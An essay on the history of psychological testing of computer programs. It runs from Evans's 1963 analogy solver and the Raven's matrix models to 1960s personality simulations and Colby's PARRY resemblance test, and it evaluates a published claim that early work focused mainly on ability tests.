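# Psychometrics and Artificial Intelligence: From Intelligence Tests to Personality and Value Assessment

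## What psychometrics measures, and the claim about its history in AI

Psychometrics is the science of measuring psychological attributes with tests. Psychologists first used it to measure intelligence and later extended it to personality, values and attitudes. Its tests now inform decisions in schools, clinics and hiring.

Since the early 1960s, researchers have also given psychological tests to computer programs. One of the first programs tested this way solved picture puzzles from a college intelligence test. Today researchers usually test language models, which are neural networks trained on text to predict and produce text, and they use personality questionnaires as well as reasoning problems. *AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) presented this wider range of tests as a departure from the field's past, which it described as mostly concerned with ability. Later papers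 give much the same history. Whether this history is right depends partly on what researchers did in the decades before language models, and partly on what counts as a test and as an ability.

### From answers to scores

A psychological test is a set of items, which are questions, statements or problems with responses that can be scored. The items are meant to measure a construct, an attribute such as reasoning ability or agreeableness. Because a construct cannot be observed directly, the tester combines the answers by a fixed rule and treats the result as a sign of the construct. Items take several forms. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes inventories, which are questionnaires with fixed answer choices, from situational judgment tests, which describe a scene (children throwing rocks at a tied-up dog, for example) and have the respondent pick or write a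 reaction.

A raw test score means little unless we know how other people did, so psychometricians compare it with the scores of a norm group, a sample of people who took the same test. For example, *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (Evans, 1964) reports that on a test of 30 geometric puzzles, the median score of American college-preparatory students rose from 17 in ninth grade to 20 in twelfth. A score of 18 is therefore above the ninth-grade median but below the twelfth-grade one. *AI Evaluation* (2014) points out that psychometricians also define an item's difficulty relative to a population, rather than deriving it from the item itself. This is awkward when testing machines, because it is unclear which population a program belongs to.

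Scores also wobble. Classical test theory, the oldest mathematical account of why, starts from one equation:

$$X = T + E$$

Here $X$ is the observed score, $T$ the true score and $E$ the error. "True score" is a technical term for the average score that the same person would get over endless independent repetitions of the test under the same conditions. Suppose a student's true score on the 30 puzzles is 20. On Monday she makes some lucky guesses and gets 22, so $E = +2$. On Thursday she is tired and gets 17, so $E = -3$. The tester sees only the observed scores, 22 and 17.

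Reliability is the consistency of scores across items, occasions and wordings. In the equation, it is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. If the true scores in this student's school have a variance of 16, and the errors are unrelated to them and have a variance of 4, the observed scores have a variance of 20. The reliability is then 16/20, or 0.8. Testers cannot see $T$, so they estimate reliability from how well scores on different items, or from different sittings, agree.

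A score can be reliable without being meaningful, because the error term contains only what varies from one sitting to the next. Anything that pushes the score the same way every time ends up in $T$. A poor reader will consistently score low on an arithmetic test written in difficult English, and the score will partly measure reading. Validity is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the tests that researchers give to language models, mentions two kinds of such evidence: whether scores correlate with something outside the test, such as job performance, and whether the answers fit the theory behind the construct.

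That evidence usually comes from human respondents and does not automatically apply to a machine. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, give the example of processing speed. Researchers treat it as an important indicator of intelligence in people, but it might have nothing to do with an AI system's cognitive ability.

### Ability, and what falls outside it

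Psychometricians commonly separate cognitive from noncognitive assessment. Cognitive assessment tests ability, scoring answers for correctness or speed. Noncognitive assessment covers personality, values, attitudes and motives, where questions have no correct answers.

Evans reproduces a cognitive item from the 1942 edition of the American Council on Education's test for college freshmen. It shows three drawings, A, B and C, and the test taker picks which of five numbered drawings relates to C as B relates to A. A has one shape inside another, and B has only the outer shape. The outer shape in C is a large circle, so the large circle alone is the only answer that earns the point.

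The Revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, one of the inventories that Pellert and colleagues used, includes the item "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her." Respondents rate how much this person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). A 6 gives a higher score on that value than a 2, but it is not a better answer.

A closely related distinction is between maximum and typical performance. An ability test is meant to record the most a respondent can do when trying hard, while a personality inventory is meant to record what the respondent usually does or prefers. Trying hard can spoil a personality inventory. For example, when a job applicant tries to look conscientious, the inventory measures how well he can do so rather than how conscientious he usually is. The two distinctions usually coincide, but whether a test measures maximum or typical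 performance depends on what the respondent is doing as well as on the wording of the items.

"Noncognitive" is a loose label that mostly means "whatever ability tests leave out", and Pellert and colleagues put it in quotation marks when they introduce it. Answering any questionnaire takes cognition, because respondents have to read the statement, recall their own conduct and compare the two. Some questionnaires also measure beliefs. One of the inventories in Pellert and colleagues' article contains the statement "Nonbinary gender identities are valid", and people who agree with it are reporting an opinion about the world.

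The opposite label has a similar problem. Ye and colleagues class heuristics and biases as cognitive constructs, but a bias resembles a trait in being a habitual tendency. In *AI Psychometrics*, which shares its main title with Pellert's paper, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) had four language models rate 13 statements about shopping on Amazon, such as whether product recommendations are easy to understand, on a scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. This is the format of an attitude survey, but Li and colleagues took the answers as evidence about the models' "psychological reasoning", which is an ability. Checking whether the scoring uses a key of correct answers is a more dependable way to sort studies than relying on either label.

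### The claim and the evidence for it

The claim appears in the conclusion of the 2024 article, where Pellert and colleagues write that their work draws on earlier "research linking psychometrics and AI, which has mainly focused on cognitive assessments". They contrast this history with their own inventories, which measure noncognitive characteristics.

The word "mainly" allows exceptions, so a single program from the 1960s with a simulated personality would not refute the claim; that would take a substantial body of older work. The claim is also limited to research that links psychometrics to AI, so a simulation of emotion that involves no measurement might fall outside it. Someone who defines such research broadly will find more exceptions than someone who requires an established test.

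The historical section of the article has the title "A Very Brief History of Psychometrics and AI", and it rests on a handful of works:

- Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies.
- Newell (1973), in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, suggested building one program that would take a whole intelligence test.
- Herbert Simon, in a working paper that Pellert and colleagues date to 1963, brought emotion into models of thinking. They present this as a reply to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had objected that machine intelligence lacked any emotional basis.
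- Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, proposed success on psychological tests as the answer to their title's question.

Three of these four works concern tests of ability. The fourth, Simon's paper, deals with emotion, but as Pellert and colleagues describe it, the work concerns changing a program's design and involves no measurement. The examples therefore fit the claim, but they only weakly support the word "mainly", because four well-known works cannot establish a proportion. The article describes no systematic search for others, and its history section skips from 1973 to the early 2000s.

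The same article's history section omits studies from 2019 onwards that put moral questions directly to language models ("Should I kill people?"). Pellert and colleagues cite these studies when discussing moral norms, and call the approach less standardized than their own. The studies count as earlier noncognitive assessments of AI only if psychometric assessment is defined broadly.

### Psychometric AI and AI psychometrics

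Psychometric AI and AI psychometrics are easily confused names for different kinds of work. Psychometric AI, which Bringsjord and Schimanski named in 2003, aims to build systems that perform well on established tests of mental ability. *Psychometric artificial intelligence* (Bringsjord, 2011) includes tests of artistic and literary creativity and of mechanical skill along with IQ tests. Pellert and colleagues use the term AI psychometrics for measuring AI systems with psychometric instruments. The researcher in this case usually wants to know the profile of a system that someone else has already built for other purposes.

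This difference partly explains the pattern that Pellert and colleagues describe. Engineers who want a target tend to choose tests on which a higher score is better, which is not true of a personality inventory. A literature made up largely of Psychometric AI would therefore contain more work on ability than on personality, whatever its researchers thought of personality.

Li and colleagues distinguish the two names, but they describe Psychometric AI as systems that integrate psychometric models into their development, whereas Bringsjord's definition requires only good performance on the tests. A third name, universal psychometrics, refers to a proposal to measure the cognitive abilities of humans, other animals and machines within one framework. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) warns against confusing it with Psychometric AI. Using AI to test people is a separate field, surveyed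 in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026).

### How later reviews repeat the history

Ye and colleagues begin their section on the time before language models by citing Pellert's article for the claim that the idea originated in the early decades of AI. They then cite Evans, Newell, Simon, and Bringsjord and Schimanski directly, citing Pellert again alongside Bringsjord and Schimanski. Li and colleagues cite Evans's paper together with Bringsjord's 2011 article and Pellert, but cite only the original works for Newell and for Bringsjord and Schimanski. They omit Simon and add universal psychometrics.

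| Work | Date of the original | Date in Ye and colleagues | Date in Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon on emotion | 1963 (working paper) | 1963 | absent |
| Evans | June 1963 (thesis), 1964 (paper) | 1964 | 1964 |
| Newell | 1973 | 1973 | 1973 |
| Bringsjord and Schimanski | 2003 | 2003 | 2003 |
| Pellert and colleagues | January 2024 | 2024 | 2023 |

The publication years are mostly correct, but the narratives around them are less accurate. Ye and colleagues describe Evans, then Newell in 1973, and then critics who said "hot cognition" (thinking coloured by emotion and motive) was missing, which prompted Simon's paper. But Simon's paper was published ten years before Newell's. Ye and colleagues seem to have taken this order from Pellert's article, which also discusses the critics and Simon after Newell.

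Li and colleagues date the joining of psychometrics and AI to the 1950s, but the earliest work they cite for it is from 1964. Pellert dates the beginning of AI itself to the 1950s. Li and colleagues also date ChatGPT to 2020, the year of GPT-3, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their date of 2023 for Pellert is probably not a mistake, because the title they list is worded differently and may belong to a preprint. But their bibliography lists a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues under the title of Pellert's published article. The views they attribute to that paper, such as that small changes in a prompt disrupt a model's answers, match those in Wang and colleagues' *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*.

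Newell's suggestion changed more as later papers repeated it. Newell listed three "possible (non-exclusive)" ways to make psychologists' experiments produce cumulative knowledge, and offered the intelligence test as "an alternative mold" for the third, without stating a preference for it. Pellert and colleagues call it the approach he "apparently preferred", and Li and colleagues describe it as a proposal that AI should perform standard intelligence tests. Pellert and colleagues also omit the word "alternative" when they quote the passage, as Bringsjord did in 2011. They cite Bringsjord's article, so they may have taken the quotation from it.

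In the next sentence, Newell credits the idea to a 1964 paper by Bert Green. Neither Pellert's history nor the two later ones mention Green. This omission and the overlap in the works they choose suggest that much of the later histories' outline comes from Pellert, even where they cite the originals. Their agreement therefore adds little to the evidence for the claim.

Histories older than Pellert's are better support, because they cannot be based on it. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, starts with Green in 1964 and goes on to Evans and Newell, though Evans's thesis, from June 1963, is a little older than Green's paper. *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (2015) runs from Evans to Bringsjord and Schimanski, and adds programs that answered analogy questions from the SAT, the American college-admission test. All of these are ability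 tests. But because both works are about measuring intelligence, the absence of machines with personalities is only slight evidence that there were few.

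## Programs written to solve intelligence-test questions

Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, the program that opens Pellert's history, for a doctoral thesis he finished at MIT in June 1963. He chose geometric analogies partly because they let him test his ideas about how programs should describe their subject matter. To solve one, a program had to break complex drawings into parts and find the change that turns one drawing into another. Many people also thought the problems took considerable intelligence, and the Educational Testing Service, an American test publisher, supplied a large set of questions from its files. Evans treated the questions mainly as hard programming problems, and his comparison with human scores takes up one paragraph of the paper.

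### How ANALOGY solved a problem

ANALOGY had no means of seeing a drawing. Evans described each one by hand as a list of dots, straight lines and arcs with their coordinates, although he thought that a fairly simple scanning program could do this job. One of his problems uses these drawings:

- A shows a rectangle inside a triangle, with a dot above them.
- B shows the rectangle to the left of the triangle, without the dot.
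- C shows a Z inside a larger closed shape, with a dot above them.

The test taker has to find the drawing that relates to C as B relates to A. There are five to choose from:

1. the same arrangement as C
2. the Z to the left of the larger shape
3. the Z inside the larger shape, without the dot
4. the dot above the larger shape, without the Z
5. the Z alone

The first half of the program splits every drawing into objects and works out how they relate. To test whether the rectangle is inside the triangle, it draws a line from a point on the rectangle to the edge of the picture and counts how often the line crosses the triangle. If the number is odd, the rectangle is inside. The program records this as INSIDE, followed by labels for the two objects, and uses the same format to record that the dot is ABOVE both. It also checks which objects have the same shape, allowing for changes of size,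 rotations and reflections, and so finds that the rectangle and the triangle in A reappear in B.

The second half of the program works only with these descriptions and does not use their geometric meaning. It first forms a rule that turns A into B by removing the object above the other two and moving the inner object to the left of the outer one. The rule also includes details about the objects' shapes, so it is too specific for C, which has no rectangle or triangle.

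The program then looks for answers that a similar rule could produce from C. Going from A to B removes one object and keeps two, so the program rejects answer 1, which would require removing no objects from C, and answer 5, which would require removing two. For each of the other answers, it deletes details from the rule until what remains turns both A into B and C into that answer. Evans calls this generalising the rule. The program does this twice for each answer, because there are two ways to pair the objects in A with those in C, which produces six rules.

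Each of the six rules provides an answer of sorts, so the program chooses between them using a crude score for "strength", roughly how much of the original rule survives. A rule for answer 3 has to drop the move to the left, because the Z stays inside the larger shape. A rule for answer 2 can keep both this move and the removal of the dot, and loses only some details about the shapes. The program chose answer 2, as did everyone Evans had consulted.

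The result also depends on which answers are available. In the item from the 1942 college test, the correct answer is the large circle alone. Evans replaced this circle with a large square and ran the program again. ANALOGY chose the square, using a different rule, which removes the outer shape and enlarges the inner one.

On another problem, ANALOGY chose answer 3, while the human consensus was answer 5. Evans describes this as a failure to agree with people and does not say which rule led to the program's answer. His wording is apt because more than one rule can fit an analogy, and credit goes to the answer based on the rule that people find most natural. A high score therefore requires some agreement with human preferences as well as skill at finding rules.

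Evans could only roughly compare the program's ability with people's, because ANALOGY had never been run on a complete test with published scores. He estimated that it could solve 15 to 20 of the 30 questions, close to the high-school medians of 17 to 20. With improvements he had already planned, he thought it might solve 25. The often-repeated claim that ANALOGY performed like a high-school student is based on Evans's estimate of its score.

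### Completing a letter series

Herbert Simon, the author of the working paper on emotion, published a program with Kenneth Kotovsky in 1963 that completed letter series. These are another common item type in intelligence tests. Unlike Evans, Simon and Kotovsky offered their program as a theory of how people solve the items. They published a further version in 1973, which Holzman, Glaser and Pellegrino (1976), in *Process training derived from a computer simulation theory*, break down into four steps. One of the fifteen series that they list is

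u r t u s t u t t u

and the test taker has to supply the next four letters. The steps work like this:

1. **Find relations between letters.** The program needs three relations for all fifteen series: two letters are the same, one follows the other in the alphabet, or one precedes the other. Here the letter u recurs in the first, fourth, seventh and tenth places, while the second, fifth and eighth letters are r, s and t, which follow each other in the alphabet.
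2. **Find the period**, the regular interval at which the relations repeat. It is three letters, so the series divides into u r t / u s t / u t t / u.
3. **Write a description of the pattern.** The first letter of each group is always u, the second moves one step through the alphabet each time, and the third is always t.
4. **Continue the pattern.** The last u begins a new group, which needs u and t to complete it. The group after that begins with u and v. The answer is u t u v.

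Kotovsky and Simon wrote the descriptions from the third step in a compact notation and found that series with longer descriptions were generally harder for people. Among high-school students, the rank correlation between description length and errors was 0.80, where 1 would mean that the two put the series in exactly the same order. Holzman and colleagues found nearly the same correlation, 0.79 and 0.77, in two groups of children from the first six grades.

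The length of a description depends only on the series and the chosen notation, so it could in principle be computed for an item that nobody has taken. The usual measure of difficulty, by contrast, requires results from a population of test-takers.

A correlation with errors does not show that people go through the program's steps, so Holzman and colleagues tried teaching the steps to children. They selected children who had failed at least eight of the fifteen series and trained half of them to find relations and periods, in about four half-hour sessions. The trained children then made 32% fewer errors on a matching test, and the untrained children made 13% fewer. This fits the theory, but the trained children had also spent about two more hours working with strings of letters. In a second experiment, children took four tests in a row without training. Third-graders did not improve, but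 fifth-graders improved about as much as trained children had, so practice alone could account for a gain of this size, at least in the older children.

### Why some of Raven's matrices are harder than others

Psychologists regard Raven's Progressive Matrices as one of the best single tests of reasoning, because its scores correlate highly with those on many other complex tests. Each problem is a three-by-three grid of figures with the bottom-right one missing, and the test taker picks the missing figure from eight alternatives. In the advanced version, nearly everyone solves the first problems and very few people solve the last ones. The psychologist John Raven ranked his problem types by intuition and clinical experience. Later editions ordered the problems by the error rates of 2,256 British adults, without a theory of what made some harder.

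Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, looked for such a theory. They recorded the eye movements of twelve students at Carnegie Mellon University who talked aloud while solving 34 of the problems. They also classified the rules behind the problems, and found that five types covered all but two of them:

- A feature stays constant across a row and changes between rows.
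- A size, position or number increases or decreases from one figure to the next.
- Two figures in a row add up to the third, or one subtracted from another gives the third.
- Three values of a feature, such as three shapes, each appear once in a row.
- Two figures in a row share a feature that the remaining one lacks.

A simple example combines three rules. Each row contains a diamond, a triangle and a square, as well as a dark, a striped and a clear line. The lines are vertical in the first row, horizontal in the second and oblique in the third. The bottom row has a diamond, a triangle, a striped line and a clear line, so the missing figure must have a square and a dark oblique line. Some wrong answers have a square but the wrong kind of line, which will attract someone who has found only the rule about shapes.

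The students solved such problems piece by piece. They compared neighbouring figures in pairs, found one rule, and then scanned the rows again for variation that it did not explain. Carpenter and colleagues built this procedure into FAIRAVEN, a program with 121 if-then instructions. It solved 23 of the 34 problems, the same as the median student. It failed when a figure had no counterpart elsewhere in the row, and it could not go back after wrongly guessing which figures belonged together. When three or four rules came up at the same time, it tried to follow them all at once and could not keep track of them.

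A second program, BETTERAVEN, could handle missing counterparts and the rule type that FAIRAVEN lacked. It also kept a record of its goals, worked on one rule at a time and could abandon a bad guess. It performed about as well as the best student, solving every problem except the two that did not fit the classification. Carpenter and colleagues then disabled parts of it to see which improvements mattered. In some versions, they limited how many rules the program could hold before it started to lose its record of remaining goals.

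| Program | Problems solved, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| BETTERAVEN | 32 |
| BETTERAVEN, limited to five rules | 28 |
| BETTERAVEN, limited to four rules | 24 |
| BETTERAVEN without the two-figure rule | 23 |
| FAIRAVEN | 23 |
| BETTERAVEN, limited to three rules | 21 |

These results and the students' errors both suggest that a problem is hard partly because of how much the solver has to keep track of. The students missed 16% of the problems with one rule and 59% of those with three or four. The number of rules in a problem, not counting those that only keep a feature constant, accounted for 57% of the variance in error rates.

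Carpenter and colleagues also tested the idea on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They taught 45 students a fixed strategy that leaves little to discover but requires the player to remember a long chain of subgoals. Errors on the puzzle correlated at 0.77 with errors on Raven's test, which is close to the typical correlation between people's scores when they take Raven's test twice.

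I would put more weight on the puzzle than on the match between the programs' scores and the students'. Carpenter and colleagues designed the programs after studying how students solved these problems. They left the two-figure rule out of FAIRAVEN partly because median students often failed problems that needed it, so its score of 23 is not much of a prediction. The programs also match the students less closely in detail than in total score. FAIRAVEN failed none of the easier problems and 90% of the harder ones, while students near the median failed 17% and 70%. Students also took longer to find each rule in problems with three rules than in problems with two, but BETTERAVEN needed about the same number of processing cycles in both.

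Explaining why items are hard is also different from explaining why some people do better on them. Unsworth and Engle (2005) discuss later studies suggesting that differences in item difficulty contribute little to how scores vary with age or with working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a short time. Counting an item's rules could therefore predict its difficulty well and still leave much of the difference between high and low scorers unexplained.

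### About thirty programs, built for different purposes

The literature that includes ANALOGY, the letter-series program and the Raven's models grew slowly for decades and then quickly. For their 2016 survey, *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, which they summarised in 2017, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tried to find every computer model that had been tested on intelligence-test problems. They found about thirty, half of them from 2011 or later. They report some twenty years of neglect after the programs of the early 1960s, until cognitive scientists returned to the subject in the 1980s.

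In 2003, the year of Bringsjord and Schimanski's proposal, Sanghi and Dowe used their own program to argue that intelligence tests were too easy to pass. Later systems are more varied. One robot handles objects to find the odd one out, another system answers questions from a test of mechanical comprehension, and Spaun, a simulated brain of 2.5 million neurons, attempts problems similar to Raven's.

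In their survey, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues identify four purposes for writing these programs. Some researchers use the tests as challenging problems that might advance AI, as Evans did, and some use them to evaluate AI systems. Others want to learn what the tests measure and what makes their items difficult, or to understand human intelligence. Carpenter and colleagues had both of the last two aims. The purposes overlap, but evaluation was the rarest in practice. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that AI researchers had not changed how they evaluated their systems, with only a few exceptions.

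Pellert claims that earlier research focused on "cognitive assessments". The tests were cognitive, but many of the researchers were trying to solve a problem or explain how people think, rather than assess anything. They used a program's score mainly to check whether their method worked.

The survey supports the other half of the claim less than its size suggests. It shows a substantial body of work on ability tests, including about fifteen models from before 2011. But like the histories older than Pellert's, it covers only work on intelligence, so we cannot use it to determine what share of all the older work concerned ability.

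### The "big switch" objection

Very few of the thirty systems could take more than one kind of test. One exception, the learning system gErl, solved Raven's matrices, odd-one-out problems and letter series. Most of the others had much of the solution to a single kind of problem built in, which is understandable if the aim is to solve that problem but makes the score hard to interpret.

Simply requiring a program to take several tests would not fix this. Suppose a programmer combines ANALOGY, the letter-series program and BETTERAVEN, and adds a few lines of code that recognise each item's type and pass the item to the right program. The combined program might do well on all three kinds of test, but it could do nothing that the original three could not already do separately. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call this the "big switch" approach.

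They suggest making tests harder to prepare for by replacing the fixed collection of questions with programs that generate new ones across many problem types. The evaluator would also create new types, for example by combining existing ones. I think the new types matter most. A generator that only produces new letter series would stop a program from memorising answers, but the letter-series program could still solve most of them. Building a separate solver for each type is a lot of work when there are many types, and impossible for types the programmer has not seen.

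The objection applies to programs whose scores are supposed to show intelligence. It is much weaker against the work of Carpenter and colleagues, who never argued that FAIRAVEN was as intelligent as a median student. Unlike a verbal theory, a specialised program can still show that a particular set of steps is enough to solve a type of item, because the program will not work if a step is missing. It can also predict which items will be hard. Finding out whether people use the same steps requires evidence from people, such as eye movements or training experiments.

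A specialised program cannot show general ability. We can infer something about a person's other abilities from a Raven's score because people who do well on the matrices also tend to do well on other reasoning tests. No similar correlation holds for these programs. BETTERAVEN matched one of the best students on the matrices but had no procedure for the Tower of Hanoi. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, similarly consider chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* too specific to measure the intelligence of machines.

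Even on the matrices, the comparison leaves out abilities that the students needed. Carpenter and colleagues gave their programs written descriptions of the figures, taken from people who had described them without trying to solve the problems. They also supplied the types of rule to look for, and the programs did not have to read the instructions. These omissions were reasonable in a study of differences between students, since all the students could see the figures and follow the instructions. For the same reason, a test designed to tell people apart does little to measure these abilities, although a machine may lack them entirely.

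## Computer simulations of personality and emotion in the 1960s and 1970s

While Evans was working on ANALOGY, other researchers were trying to make computers imitate what intelligence tests leave out, such as moods, anxieties and differences of character. They held a conference in June 1962 at the Educational Testing Service and Princeton University. *Computer simulation of personality* (Tomkins & Messick, 1963) contains the conference papers and discussions. The Educational Testing Service had also supplied Evans's geometric analogies.

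In *Computer Models and Personality Theory*, a research memorandum for the Educational Testing Service, Messick (1962) pointed out that an AI program can solve a problem without imitating how people solve it. He considered such programs largely irrelevant to simulating personality, and would probably have included ANALOGY among them.

Messick wanted to use simulations to improve theories of personality. A psychologist who turns a theory into a program has to state every step exactly, which exposes gaps and contradictions that ordinary prose can hide. Running the program then shows what the theory implies, even if the theory has too many interacting parts to follow on paper. Messick thought individual differences were no harder to handle in a program than in personality theory generally. A researcher with these aims might test a program to see whether the theory behind it was right, but would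 have no particular reason to ask what the program itself was like.

### Aldous and its variants

The conference volume included Aldous, a simulation by the psychologist John Loehlin. A 1972 review of Michael Apter's *The Computer Simulation of Behavior* describes Aldous as a set of related programs that react emotionally to what they encounter. Loehlin had to define emotion strictly in terms of cues from the environment and a few behavioural parameters set by the programmer. Aldous also learned, so its reaction to an object depended partly on its past. It responded consistently to objects it had never encountered, and it had moods, mixed emotions, and states resembling frustration and satisfaction. The reviewer thought an experienced Aldous was as unpredictable as any human.

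Loehlin gave Aldous different "personalities" by changing its parameters. In addition to the original, he made a Decisive and a Hesitant Aldous, and later a Radical and a Conservative one. Apter wanted Aldous to be able to make plans and to change the parameters that governed how it formed and revised its attitudes. The second request implies that these parameters were fixed, so an Aldous could learn to react differently to an object but could not change how it learned. The reviewer hesitated to call its reactions emotions because Aldous had no physiological responses and no control over its environment.

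A personality test infers a trait from behaviour, whereas Loehlin chose the trait and then observed the behaviour. "Hesitant" therefore described how he had set up the program. It would have been a measurement only if someone who did not know the settings had inferred them from the program's reactions. Loehlin later turned to measurement. McArdle (2014), in *Loehlin's Original Models and Model Contributions*, traces his path from these simulations to latent variable models, statistical models that estimate unobserved attributes from observed scores.

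The volume also contained a simulation of a neurotic process by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and one of "hot" cognition by the psychologist Robert Abelson. Both men later worked on how to tell whether a simulation resembles the people it is supposed to imitate. To test this, Colby had psychiatrists rate a program.

### How psychometricians saw the computer

Psychometricians had been interested in simulation for some years. *Simulation of Cognitive Processes*, the Social Science Research Council's report on a summer institute it ran in 1958, lists Lyle Jones and Bert Green among the participants. Newell later credited Green with the idea of a program that takes intelligence tests. *Beyond Babbage* (Jones, 1963), Jones's presidential address to the Psychometric Society in September 1963, described three uses for computers in psychology.

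The first was data processing. Ten years earlier, a moderate-sized factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many scores, had taken several months of labour, but a computer could now do it in minutes. Jones worried that the speed would tempt researchers to run programs that did not suit their data.

Computers could also serve as laboratory equipment. In experiments at Jones's laboratory in North Carolina, a computer drew random samples, asked people to estimate an unknown proportion from them, and recorded their winnings. People performed more steadily than they did with a human experimenter. They also seemed less likely to suspect they were playing a game against the experimenter.

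The remaining use was to model human behaviour. Some models were mathematical, while others manipulated symbols in steps meant to match a person's thinking. Jones warned that people who built the second kind often drifted from their purpose. They started from principles that at least superficially resembled human psychology, but were then tempted to judge the program by its consistency and success instead of by how closely it matched human thought. The finished program might reproduce human behaviour through a process that people do not use. He named Abelson and Colby among four researchers who had resisted this temptation.

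The temptation is probably stronger for someone writing a program to solve test questions, because the program has a score and every change that raises it looks like progress. A simulated neurosis has no obvious equivalent of a score, since it is hard to say what would make one good other than its resemblance to a neurotic person.

Jones also praised work by Edward Johnson, who had studied how eleven people solved concept-formation problems. Johnson built one general model with parameters he could set to match a particular person's style. The model's solutions were then essentially indistinguishable from that person's. Loehlin varied Aldous in a similar way, but Johnson had real people to compare his model with. Jones considered Johnson's approach promising because most simulations either described an ideal that no individual need resemble or fitted only one individual.

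The computer does not take a test in any of these three roles. Jones did see a task for measurement in the third role: developing criteria for how well a model matches a human subject, at intermediate steps as well as in the final result. A psychometrician in 1963 could therefore be enthusiastic about computers and know about the simulations of personality without thinking of the computer as having psychological attributes to measure.

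### Neisser's criticism and Simon's reply

Ulric Neisser thought that simulations of thinking lacked something more basic. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, quotes a 1963 article in which Neisser named three features of human thought that he found in no existing or planned program:

- Human thinking is part of a cumulative process of growth and development.
- It begins in close association with emotions and never entirely loses this connection.
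- Almost all human activity serves several motives at once.

Simon agreed that existing programs differed visibly from people in these respects. His paper addressed emotion and multiple motives and left growth to another paper. He had presented an earlier version of the paper as a lecture at Harvard in March 1963, which fits the date Pellert and colleagues give for his working paper.

He started with a processor that does only a few things at a time and follows a hierarchy of goals. To walk to a certain block, for example, it repeats a routine for walking one block and another for crossing an intersection, each made up of smaller steps. Everything it does serves the top goal, so it seems single-minded in a way that people are not.

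Simon argued that such a processor could pursue several motives without any emotion. It could put goals in a queue, so that a new need waits until the current task is over. A task might end because the processor had succeeded, done well enough, run out of time or tried all its methods. A single goal could also include several conditions. People who want dinner usually want food that is legally obtained, properly cooked and eaten in an acceptable way. Chess programs already weighed the safety of their pieces against control of the centre and other aims.

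A queue is too slow in an emergency, so Simon added a monitoring process that runs alongside the main task and can interrupt it. It responds to sudden events that may signal danger, to bodily needs such as hunger, and to memories that arouse anxiety. Simon identified emotion with this interrupt system. He considered most interruptions useful, but one that keeps recurring before the response is complete can disorganise behaviour.

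Practice changes what causes an interruption. A beginner who tries to talk while cycling keeps breaking off the conversation to attend to the road. An experienced cyclist can do both with few interruptions and shows less emotion. In dealings with other people, practice can increase or reduce interruptions, because we learn to notice more social signals that call for a response but also learn to anticipate them. Simon admitted that his theory made no definite prediction about whether social life becomes more or less emotional with practice.

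It did give predictions about learning. A hungry rat that gets an electric shock while looking for food should learn where the shock occurs, even though the location has nothing to do with finding food. A hungrier rat should be harder to interrupt, and so should learn less about the shock.

These are predictions about animals, and Simon wrote that his purpose was to discuss human behaviour, not the capabilities of computers. He pointed to simple interrupt mechanisms in existing programs but did not present a new program with emotions or measure anyone's emotions. He said little about how emotions feel, and thought the theory probably did not cover intense reactions to music. If his account is right, a program can have a mechanism that serves the same functions as emotion. That answers part of Neisser's criticism, but the paper is not a counterexample to Pellert's claim about assessment.

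### Testing a simulated paranoid patient

Colby's later program, PARRY, comes much closer to simulating a personality. It played a paranoid patient in a typed interview with a psychiatrist. In a later version, one part analysed the interviewer's words, while another assessed the state of the interview and chose a reply that served the simulated patient's intentions.

*A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) based its method on Abelson's proposal to measure a simulation along a particular dimension by using human comparisons. Suppose that judges who read typed answers can tell a man from a woman 70% of the time. The researcher then secretly replaces the man with a program meant to imitate him. If the judges pick out the woman 90% of the time, the program is "too male", and if they do so only 55% of the time, it is not male enough.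 Abelson wanted researchers to repeat the procedure with other dimensions, such as intelligence or experience.

Colby and colleagues chose paranoia as their dimension partly because psychiatrists agreed on this diagnosis unusually often, 85 to 95% of the time. Eight psychiatrists each used a teletype to interview PARRY and a hospital patient diagnosed with paranoia, without knowing that either might be a program. They rated every reply for paranoia on a scale from 0 to 9 and also gave a running rating of each interviewee as a whole.

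The researchers prepared a weak version of PARRY, which was suspicious, and a strong version, which also had a system of delusions. They sent transcripts to 105 randomly chosen psychiatrists, of whom 33 returned usable ratings. Each of the 33 also rated an interview with a patient who was not paranoid. Almost all of these ratings were zero, so the teletype alone was not making people seem paranoid.

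Counting both groups of psychiatrists, there were 41 pairs of final ratings:

| Version of PARRY | PARRY more paranoid | Tie | Patient more paranoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Weak | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| Both | 15 | 6 | 20 |

PARRY was thus the more paranoid of the two in 15 of the 35 pairs without a tie, or 43% (95% confidence interval 27 to 59%). The interval includes 50%, the figure expected if PARRY and the patients were equally paranoid, and Colby and colleagues concluded that the simulation was successful.

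When the two versions are considered separately and ties are excluded, psychiatrists rated the strong version as more paranoid than the patient in 11 of 13 cases, but the weak version in only 4 of 22. Neither version matched the patients, and the overall figure is close to 50% because the strong version was too paranoid and the weak version not paranoid enough. The evidence is also limited, since all 41 pairs of ratings concern the same eight pairs of interviews, and only four patients took part, one of them four times.

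The difference in ratings between the versions is better evidence than the overall figure. Colby and colleagues had made one version more paranoid, and psychiatrists who did not know this gave it higher ratings. There was no such blind rating in the description of Aldous, where the programmer chose the names of the personalities.

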